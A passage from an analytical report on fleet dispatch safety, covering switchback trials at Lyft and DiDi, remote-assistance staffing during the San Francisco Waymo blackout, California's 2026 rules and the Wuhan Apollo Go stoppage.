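| 4 hours | 84 | 2 points | 50% |
| 8 hours | 42 | 3 points | 75% |

With two-hour blocks, the gain rises during each new-policy block and fades during each old-policy block. The average gain is the same in both, so a useful policy appears to have no effect. With longer blocks, discarding the first two hours of each gives the right answer, but there is less data and there are fewer blocks to compare, so one rainy evening or football match can distort the result.

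How long each policy should run before the trial switches to the other depends on how quickly the change takes effect. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes a DiDi trial that switched every 30 minutes. The new policy decided whether and how long to delay a possible match, which probably changes the fleet's position less than steering cars towards busy districts. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after the learned dispatcher came on, so Azagirre and colleagues concluded that they would need blocks of more than four hours, unusually long for the company, to measure its full effect.

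Analysts can test for carry-over, but accounting for it reduces the effective sample size. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives the example of 300 blocks with carry-over that lasts five blocks. The analysis then has to group the blocks in sixes, which leaves only 50 groups. An operator should decide before the trial how long a carry-over to allow for, because the paper treats choosing that length from the same results used to judge the policy as only exploratory.

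Regular alternation causes a different error. A day contains six four-hour blocks, so if the new policy runs from midnight to 4 am, under strict alternation it also runs from 4 pm to 8 pm every day, and the old policy never runs during the evening rush. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) explains that fixed blocks can coincide with such cycles, or with the schedules of other experiments, and make ordinary variation look like an effect. It proposes using blocks of random length.

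Lyft instead chose a policy at random for each time block in the first week and used the other policy in the matching block of the second. If the new policy ran from 5 pm on the first Monday, the old one ran from 5 pm on the next. Each region had its own random schedule, so a national holiday or an app failure wouldn't affect the same policy everywhere. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) analyses trials with many units, such as regions, in which a separate random draw decides each unit's policy at each switching point. Its design limits the uncertainty of the estimate in the worst case, though another design might be more precise in ordinary conditions.

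### Stopping a trial early

Companies often fix the length of a trial in advance, commonly at two weeks. If the new policy is clearly better before then, continuing the trial needlessly gives half the passengers worse service. But analysts who check every day and stop at the first good result will approve too many useless policies. With a 5% chance of a false positive at each check, seven independent checks would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time. Daily checks reuse the earlier days' data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

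*Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (King, 2022) describes a solution that statisticians adapted from medical trials. In this method, called alpha-spending, analysts set a total allowance for false positives and use part of it at each check, so early results must be stronger than in a single test at the end. In a ride-hailing example, daily checks after the first week found a significant difference on day 12 of 14. The method also estimates each policy's long-run value from the state of the market, including where drivers are, to account for carry-over.

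Stopping a trial for harm needs a different rule. If vehicles under the new policy block a fire station, the operator should end the trial at once, without waiting for statistical significance. Stopping early because income has risen also makes the trial less likely to reveal a rare failure, since one might have appeared in the remaining days.

### Results at Lyft and DiDi

Lyft ran its experiment for about a month in 2021, with separate trials for dense and sparse markets. It discarded data from just before and just after each switch. Under the learned dispatcher, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. These are relative changes, so if 4% of requests had no driver before, about 3.5% would have none afterwards. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra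 revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Nearly all of the people who reported these results were current or former Lyft employees, and the published account gives no margins of error. The team also tried many versions. Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) describes a dashboard that showed each measure in red or green, and more than a year of refinement before everything turned green. The best result from many trials tends to be a lucky one, so it matters whether the final estimate came from a separate trial that wasn't used to choose the winning version. The published accounts don't make this clear.

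A dispatcher that keeps learning can also spoil other teams' experiments. If Lyft tests a new fare while the matching policy is changing, analysts can't easily tell which change affected passengers. Lyft could freeze the learned values during the fare trial, but it would then be testing the fare under a dispatcher that no longer adapts.

DiDi tested its online-learning dispatcher for two weeks in five cities, switching policies every three hours. A day contains eight such blocks, so strict alternation would give each policy the same hours every day, and the published description doesn't mention reversing the order between days. DiDi's researchers measured an average rise of 1.34% in driver income and 0.42% in the completion rate. The average gives more weight to cities with more requests, and Cities I and II supplied 86% of all requests, so it reflects little of what happened in the two smallest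 cities, where the completion rate fell.

### Safety events that a trial will miss

These trials measure income, waiting, cancellations and ratings. DiDi's included about 12 million requests, which is enough to detect a small change in the completion rate. But a fleet-wide stoppage affects a whole city at once, so the relevant sample size is the number of city-days. Running the new policy half the time in five cities for 14 days gives 35 city-days, which would probably not include a stoppage that occurs once in 200 city-days. The safety case should address how much confidence an operator can draw from a period without failures.

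Discarding data around each switch between policies makes sense when estimating income, but it can also remove a traffic jam that began in that period. A jam caused by the new policy may also last into the next block and be counted against the old policy. The operator should therefore log safety incidents for every minute of the trial and trace each to the instructions that preceded it. Near misses, such as a street reaching its limit on cars, are more common than blockages, so they give more information in two weeks.

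The DiDi and Lyft fleets had human drivers, who could refuse a trip or avoid a traffic jam. A similar trial of robotaxis would lack that protection, so its hard limits would have to be active from the first day.

### Wider release

A good result in one market may not carry over to another. Lyu and colleagues expect ProfiLLM's live gains to extend beyond City A because it also did well in simulations of two other cities. In DiDi's earlier trial, however, a single dispatcher raised income in large cities but lowered it in one of the small ones. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that matching by distance already works well where cars and passengers are sparse. An operator should repeat the trial in each kind of market, including small cities and those with an unusual road layout.

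Once the new policy runs everywhere all the time, the operator has no blocks under the old policy to compare it with. DiDi faced this problem after fully launching its dispatcher in one large city in late December 2021. Its researchers used records from 36 other cities in the region to estimate what would have happened without the launch. They chose a weighted mix of those cities whose past results had tracked the launch city's, then measured how far the launch city's results diverged from the mix. They estimated a gain of about 5.3%.

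The 5.3% figure from the launch is much higher than the 1.34% from the trial, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that switching every three hours had hidden some long-term benefits. But the 5.3% is based on an undisclosed mixture of measures, not income alone. The launch also fell in the holiday season, and the researchers note that seasonal changes may explain some of the difference. A better approach is to keep a few cities, or an occasional day in each city, on the old policy, so that the operator loses a little income but can still compare the two policies directly.

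### Rollback

A switchback trial gives the operator practice at rollback because it repeatedly returns the fleet to the old policy. The software changes in moments, but the fleet takes longer because its cars are still where the new policy sent them. If Lyft's market needs two to three hours to settle after the new policy starts, it may need about as long after a rollback. Cars already on their way to a crowded street will keep coming unless someone cancels their trips.

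The old policy also has to remain usable. If engineers stop updating its predictions after the launch, an operator who restores it six months later may get values learned from a different season. Operators can avoid this by running the old policy alongside the new one without letting it dispatch vehicles. If the dispatcher learns during service, they should also save dated copies of the learned values, because restoring the earlier program with corrupted values would leave the fault in place.

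An operator could roll back partially by making the matching system rely less on learned values when their accuracy falls. This would work for a gradual decline, but the accuracy of income predictions wouldn't reveal that forty cars had gathered outside a fire station. The operator also needs separate triggers, such as the number of cars on a street or the number stopped in traffic lanes. Before the trial, it should decide which triggers start a rollback automatically and who can order one by hand.

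## Providing enough human help when many vehicles need it at once

When a car has stopped in a traffic lane, someone has to answer its request for help or go to the street and drive it away. Restoring an old dispatch policy won't move it. On an ordinary day, only a few cars need this help at a time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many Waymo cars to send requests for help at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars got in the way of an ambulance and two fire crews.

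### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless vehicle requests remote assistance when a person's judgement might help it decide what to do. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, staff can see what the car's software detects and plans to do, and may suggest a path. Waymo's staff also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean or still occupied.

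In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle in real time over a network, so even a short delay can cause a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous. A car that is waiting for advice can usually stay where it is, so a late answer mainly makes it block the road for longer.

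Some companies let remote staff advise a car and, in limited cases, move it. Tesla told the senator in its letter that staff may take control as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, specially trained staff have a tool that can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep off the road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Remote driving can clear a lane without a field crew, but it probably occupies a staff member for much longer than answering a yes-or-no question.

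### What companies disclose about staffing

Waymo says it has about 70 assistance staff for 3,000 vehicles. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines and serve the whole fleet, so the figure doesn't show how many could help in one city during an emergency. About half are in the United States, including the entire Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing. That team therefore probably has no more than about 35 people on duty, or one for every 86 vehicles, and it does the kind of work that emergencies create most.

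Waymo told the senator that a car gets an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time a person takes to consider the question. It also said that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. An average from ordinary days gives little idea of how long cars would wait when many need help at once.

All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Hubbard later reported a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles for Waymo in California, but this presumably leaves out requests that a car made while it was still moving. Without knowing the number of requests and how long each one takes, an outsider can't work out whether 70 people are enough.

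Waymo's median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Nuro's figure is 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility's is between 100 and 140, with a worst case of 500. The senator's office considers these differences a safety risk. They could matter if the scene changed while a staff member was answering, but a tenth of a second is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes for someone to become free.

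China was once much more cautious. Its regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, a website enthusiastic about Waymo's progress.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for a reply.

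The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. Together, the two filings give this timeline.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
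| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:28 pm | The city asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers report a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
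| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) is a count of stops rather than cars.

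Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, most crossings would not have involved a long wait.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, but that figure would include a car that had blocked a street for 40 minutes first. Waymo hasn't published how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in early January Waymo wouldn't say how many stops there were, calling the number a trade secret. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but SFCTA, the county transportation authority, notes that Waymo's representatives still declined to give durations at a hearing before the city's supervisors on 2 March.

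For the remaining stops, someone had to go out and retrieve the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. The city documented at least four cases in which responders moved a car, and believes the true number is higher because its staff had to put more urgent work ahead of filing reports.

### Dispatchers on hold

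The stopped cars delayed emergency crews and also took up city dispatchers' time. To get the cars moved, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The emergency call centre was already under strain, with 3,978 calls that day compared with an average of 2,785.

An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff had asked Waymo to move a car that was in its way, and 27 minutes later they had to call again to ask when a field team would come. On Grant Avenue, a car blocked the road to an active fire, and a dispatcher trying to report it was still on hold ten minutes after calling. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that by then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck,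 at 5:46 pm.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The outage also caused gridlock, and SFMTA accepts that it is hard to separate out the cars' share of the disruption.

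Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble started. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. Emergency management director Mary Ellen Carroll said at the March hearing that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be partly right. The surge in requests may have begun at 5 pm, but the blocked crew at the substation and the first hotline calls came at least two hours earlier.

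The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The company therefore had six months' warning before the blackout that its hotline could fail in an emergency. Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" for its fleet, which may be true of the dark signals.

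### A queueing example

Waymo's staffing that evening isn't public, so the numbers here are hypothetical. An operator has 800 cars in a city and 10 remote staff, who take 30 seconds to answer a request. Each can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 1,200.

On a normal day, each of the 800 cars makes one request per hour, which keeps the staff busy two-thirds of the time. If requests arrive at random, about one in six has to wait for a free staff member, and the average wait is less than two seconds. The operator could reasonably conclude that it has enough staff.

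Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 8,000 requests an hour, almost seven times what the staff can handle. The staff answer 20 requests a minute, so once the queue has settled, each car gets an answer every 800 ÷ 20 = 40 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 34, so at any moment about 34/40 of the fleet, or 680 cars, is stopped in the street.

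The queue also grows very quickly. If the change affects every car at once, the number standing after t minutes is roughly

680 × (1 − e^(−t/6))

That gives 430 cars after six minutes and nearly 590 after twelve. If an operator takes an hour to decide what to do, the streets will have filled long before then.

The operator can hire more staff, reduce the number of requests or take cars off the road. The table assumes evenly spaced requests, so real waits would be somewhat longer in the rows with no queue. The wait includes the 30 seconds for the answer.

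| Situation | Wait for an answer | Cars standing | Cars moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 10 staff, a request every 6 minutes | 34 min | 680 | 120 |
| The same, with 20 staff | 14 min | 560 | 240 |
| The same, with 62 staff | 30 s | 62 | 738 |
| 10 staff, a request every 12 minutes | 28 min | 560 | 240 |
| 10 staff, a request every 40 minutes | 30 s | 10 | 790 |
| 10 staff, 400 cars, a request every 6 minutes | 14 min | 280 | 120 |
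| 10 staff, 130 cars, a request every 6 minutes | 30 s | 10 | 120 |

Doubling the staff reduces the number of stopped cars by less than a fifth. The operator would need at least 62 people to clear the queue, or one for every 13 cars, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could borrow staff from other cities, as Waymo's shared pool allows, if those cities were not having an emergency at the same time.

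Withdrawing cars costs less service than it seems to. With 10 staff and a request every six minutes, about 120 cars are moving whether the operator has 130 on the road or 800. The other 670 carry no one anywhere and only block the street. In general, the largest fleet that the staff can support without a queue is

staff × (driving time between requests + answering time) ÷ answering time

This comes to 10 × 6.5 ÷ 0.5 = 130 cars in the blackout and 1,210 on a normal day. A dispatch system could use this number as a hard limit, recalculate it every minute and stop assigning trips when the fleet exceeds it. Zoox already does something similar. It told the senator in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistance staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

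The withdrawal has to start early, because cars returning to the depot must cross the same dark junctions. If 600 cars each needed two answers from staff on the way, answering them would occupy all ten staff for an hour. Sending each car to the nearest legal parking space would require fewer answers. Waiting for the power to return is also slow, because with 680 cars already stopped, the queue would take about another hour to clear after requests fell back to one per hour.

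The operator can also change which cars get answered first. Ten people who each take 30 seconds per request will together finish one about every three seconds, so a car with top priority would wait about that long even while the others waited 34 minutes. This doesn't reduce the number of stopped cars, but it could free the one blocking an ambulance. The operator first has to know which car that is, and the quickest way to find out may be a call from a dispatcher. SFCTA records that at the March hearing, Waymo's representatives blamed the surge in requests from cars for the slow answers on the hotline too. If so, the surge also delayed the information the company needed to set priorities.

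The example is considerably worse than the real blackout, because it would produce about 1,200 long stops every hour, whereas Waymo recorded 1,593 in eleven hours. The real cars asked for help less often, got answers faster, or spent less time in the affected area.

### Who was responsible, and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. In his view, the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

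The queueing example supports him on timing. If Waymo had stopped taking new trips at 3 pm, when it was already recalling some cars, far fewer would have been out at 5 pm. Stopping then would have made travel harder for some passengers who were relying on cars because their train stations had closed, and it might have proved unnecessary, since most small power cuts never lead to a surge. But an unnecessary two-hour suspension does much less harm than blocking a fire engine.

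Management and software are harder to separate than Koopman suggests. The software worked as intended, since engineers had designed the cars to request confirmation at some dark signals and wait for it. That design made sense for a small fleet but no longer suited one of this size. Waymo said afterwards that it had set up the procedure during early deployment and was now adjusting it to its current scale, according to Cyprus Mail.

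Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and once advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations. She told Cyprus Mail that regulators should make sure backup staff are available in a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both think operators should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. In the example, ten staff would have been enough for an operator with 130 cars during the blackout, so tying the conditions to fleet size makes sense.

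Waymo apologised at the hearing but argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address. It pointed to changes it had already made. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they ask for fewer confirmations. The company has also revised its response to power cuts, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It told the supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents but, KQED reports, could not say how many people it had added.

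The blackout marker is probably the most useful of these changes. In the example, spacing requests 40 minutes apart does as much to end the queue as hiring 52 more people. But the marker helps only with dark signals. After an earthquake, cars would also need help with rubble, cracked roads, crowds and police officers directing traffic. Koopman similarly says that an operator that handled a blackout badly should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake. The alert could cover other emergencies too, if Waymo extends it to a sudden rise in requests of any kind.

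Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned whether the city should rely on staff in the Philippines during an emergency, KQED reports. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that location "had no implications" for what happened. Based on the published evidence, he is probably right, because the cars were waiting for a staff member to become available, and the extra tenth of a second of network delay made no difference. Having several sites also helps if one loses power.

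SFMTA wants companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises. It also wants to know where each stop happened and how long it lasted. Asking for exercises is more practical than asking for a fixed number of staff, since an exercise would show whether the alert, the hotline and the recall work together. Operators could test the same sequence in simulation, as long as they limit how many requests the simulated staff can answer at once.

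### Attention and automatic approval

Adding staff doesn't help much if they approve every request without looking properly, and routine confirmations encourage this. If the correct answer is "wait" only once in 200 requests, someone who always answers "go" will be right 99.5% of the time. A supervisor who checks 50 of those answers at random has a 78% chance of finding no mistake.

Performance targets may make this worse. Waymo judges its staff on correctness and speed, and they can work faster by paying less attention. During a surge, knowing that hundreds of cars are waiting may also push them to rush.

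Cars may not always reject unsafe advice from remote assistants, although the companies say they will and that a wrong answer therefore can't cause harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it shows why the car and the person are not fully independent checks. A car asks for help when its own software is uncertain, so it may be least able to recognise a bad answer to the question it has asked.

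Long shifts can also reduce attention. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, according to Interiano, with breaks away from their desks. Tesla's shifts include about seven and a half hours of active work, and its software checks for signs of inattention. Waymo lets staff log out whenever they are tired and passes their work to someone else. Handing work over like this is sensible on a normal day, but in a long emergency people will tire at about the same time, so the operator needs replacements on call.

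An operator can test whether remote staff are paying attention by mixing recorded scenes, where the right answer is known to be "wait", into their live requests. Waymo already uses recorded events in training, so it could also use them during shifts and pause the tests when requests surge.

The operator can also reduce unnecessary requests for help. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed. If records show that staff almost never change the car's planned action in a certain kind of scene, these requests add little safety and take staff time away from cars that need help. Before removing them, the operator should closely review the few cases in which staff did overrule the car, because those cases may justify keeping the requests.

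### California's rules from 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state for a vehicle that can't continue.

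California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires remote assistants to be trained and certified for their tasks and to hold a valid driving licence. The state accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. Assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. If a vehicle has an override system that lets responders move it, the assistant must be able to help them use it. These requirements apply to fleets in commercial service and to those still in testing.

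Since 1 July 2026, each company has also had to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Responders standing next to a vehicle must also be able to reach someone by voice within 30 seconds. The people who answer must know the vehicle's situation, so a general call centre would not be enough.

Companies should be able to meet the phone standard fairly cheaply. San Francisco's 31 calls during the blackout, including time on hold, took up about half of the five hours between 3 pm and 8 pm. Two or three dedicated staff could probably have answered nearly all of them immediately. A worse disaster would produce more calls, but answering them would still take far fewer staff than responding to the cars' requests for help.

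The rule covers only the time until someone answers, but the ambulance needed a clear road. If remote staff can't move the car, a responder has to use the override or a field crew has to reach it through the same jammed streets. Operators therefore need enough field crews stationed around the city to back up the hotline, and many more for a stoppage that halts much of a fleet, as in Wuhan.

The rules also seem to set no minimum number of staff and no time limit for answering a vehicle's own request for help. Neither the Assembly's summary nor California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions either requirement. Companies must report each case in which a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. No more than about 64 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout would meet that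 definition, because in all the others the car eventually drove on.

Federal rules may not close this gap either. Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting, according to his office. That list does not include the spare capacity that Cummings asked for. A company could meet all of these standards, with licensed American staff and a fast connection, and still have only ten people to help 680 waiting cars.

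## Stopping or redirecting a whole fleet, with or without a connection

An operator with 680 cars waiting for help should have taken most of them off the road earlier. To do that, it needs a few fleet-wide commands that override the dispatch agent. The cars also need stored instructions for when those commands can't reach them.

### Five fleet commands

The simplest command is to stop accepting trips. The operator's servers can carry it out without contacting any car, because they only have to stop offering rides while the cars finish their current trips. The other four commands have to reach the vehicles, and tell them to avoid an area, leave an area, park in a legal space nearby, or return to the depot in waves.

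| Command | If it comes late | If it is wrong | If it never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop accepting trips | More people are on board when the trouble starts | Passengers lose a service that was working | The servers keep sending cars out |
| Avoid an area | Some cars are already inside | Cars stay out of safe streets and crowd the ones around them | Cars follow their old maps into the area |
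| Leave an area | Traffic may have blocked the way out | Cars drive towards the danger | Cars stay and may obstruct emergency crews |
| Park | Cars have already stopped in traffic lanes | Several cars head for the same space, or for a fire lane | Cars keep driving or stop where they are |
| Return in waves | Batteries run low on the road | Too many cars reach the depot at once | Cars stay out until they need charging |

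Cars have to return in waves because a depot can take in only so many at a time. Suppose 600 cars go back to a depot that admits one every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. If they all arrive within an hour, 480 are still outside when the hour ends. At 7 metres per car, they form a queue of more than 3 kilometres on public streets. The operator should call back 120 an hour and park the rest until their turn.

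Each car should confirm that it received a command and report when it has carried it out, so that staff can follow up on the cars that did neither. Commands should also have an expiry time. Otherwise, a car that misses the message ending a road closure may keep avoiding that street for days.

An operator may also want a command that makes every car stop where it is, which would be right if a software fault were making cars drive dangerously. California already requires remote staff to be able to do this to a single car, and California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the rules as modified in January 2026, specifies that the car stops "in its current travel path". That helps when a police officer wants one car to stay put. Sending the same order to the whole fleet would fill the traffic lanes with stopped cars, so it would be sensible to require two people to approve it. In Wuhan, a large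 part of a fleet stopped in this way, apparently without anyone ordering it.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported in *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* that police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu told reporters that lorries were passing fast on both sides and that the car's SOS button had not connected him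 to anyone.

At about 10 pm the car drove itself to the side of the road. Lu still didn't dare to get out because the road was elevated. He called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm. HK01 reports that he had been stuck for nearly two hours by 10 pm, which would mean his car had stopped well before the first call to police.

Another passenger, Ms Zhou, told reporters that her car kept warning her of a problem and telling her not to open the door. It drove for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road, where a passing traffic officer eventually helped her leave. She still had to pay the fare. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly cut off one passenger's SOS calls, and that the passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

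Some people got help much faster. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car stopped just after a turn. A message on the screen said staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within about 15 seconds reached a person, who blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally. The SOS line was working for at least some cars, so other calls may have failed because there were too few staff, as happened with Waymo's hotline in San Francisco, and not because the line was dead.

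The conflicting reports about the doors can mostly be reconciled. Lu could open his but was afraid of the traffic, and Zhou's car told her not to open hers. None of these passengers describes a door that wouldn't open. A working door is of little use to someone in the middle lane of a ring road, so an operator can't assume that passengers can always get out safely.

Reports differ more on the numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes a figure of more than 100 stopped cars to the police, but HK01's account of the police notice gives no number. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the outage, puts it at 80 to 100. The Los Angeles Times says only that the Wuhan fleet had "hundreds" of cars, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400. If 100 and 400 are both right, a quarter of the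 fleet stopped. The rest may have been off the road, or the fault may not have affected them.

Police reported no injuries. Wang mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and the article published after 100 days also describes several rear-end crashes. The news agency EFE reported in Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) that there were no accidents. The videos make that hard to accept, although nobody seems to have published a crash count.

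### What stopped the cars

The only official cause so far is a "system failure", the phrase the police used in their notice of 1 April. They called the finding preliminary and said the investigation was continuing.

According to the press article published after 100 days, which is more specific, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, and this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop in place. The article gives no source for this, but other evidence supports it. The voice in Lu's car and the staff on the SOS line both blamed the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. An unnamed industry insider quoted by HK01 thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check.

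By Lu's account, his car also drove itself to the roadside after the SOS system finally responded, so its sensors, steering and brakes probably still worked, at least by then. It may have stayed stopped for nearly two hours because it lacked permission to move.

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation and the company's corrective measures. They don't appear to have done so. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and had not replied to questions sent on 26 August.

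Apollo Go's customer service first told Wang that the Wuhan service had resumed, then confirmed on 1 April that it was suspended citywide. The suspension lasted about four months, during which most of the cars stood under covers in remote car parks. At the start of August, residents found they could order rides again in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on simpler suburban roads, and some people in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. National authorities had meanwhile completed a sector-wide safety review, during which they issued no new robotaxi permits. No cause has been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the same fault could stop the fleet again.

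### One stopped car and a hundred

Stopping in a minimal risk condition makes sense for a single car with a fault. If its software can no longer reliably determine the car's position or surroundings, stopping is usually safer than driving on. Other traffic goes round the car, and a crew soon removes it.

The reasoning fails when many cars stop for the same reason. Suppose a car standing in a fast lane has a 1% chance of being hit in each half hour, and the operator has 20 crews that each need half an hour to remove a car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, each stands for half an hour, and the expected number of collisions is one. If all 100 stop on the same evening, the crews need five rounds to clear them, so the last cars stand for two and a half hours and the expected number of collisions rises to three.

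The real difference would probably be greater, because the crews would have to drive through traffic jams that the stopped cars had caused. Passengers would compete for the same few phone lines, and a fire engine could turn away from one blocked street and reach another.

Testing one car at a time won't reveal this problem. Each Wuhan car may have done what its designers intended, as Waymo's cars did when they waited for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The operator has to decide in advance what the cars should do when they all lose the connection at once.

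### Reaching a safer place without a connection

The first step is to distinguish a lost connection from a failure of the car itself. A car with failing brakes should stop quickly, but one that has only lost its connection can still detect its surroundings and steer, so it can drive a little further. On an elevated road with exits 2 kilometres apart, a car at 60 km/h is never more than two minutes from the next exit. Driving for two minutes without remote help seems a much smaller risk than sitting stopped in a traffic lane for two hours. Aurora's driverless trucks follow the same principle when they pull off the freeway because remote staff haven't answered.

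The dispatch system can prepare for a lost connection in advance. Every few minutes, it could reserve a stopping place near each car's route, such as a parking bay or a wide shoulder, and the car would store the location. If the connection failed, each car would have its own place to stop. If the cars chose for themselves instead, those in the same district might all head for the same lay-by, just as idle cars crowd together when they all follow the same learned values.

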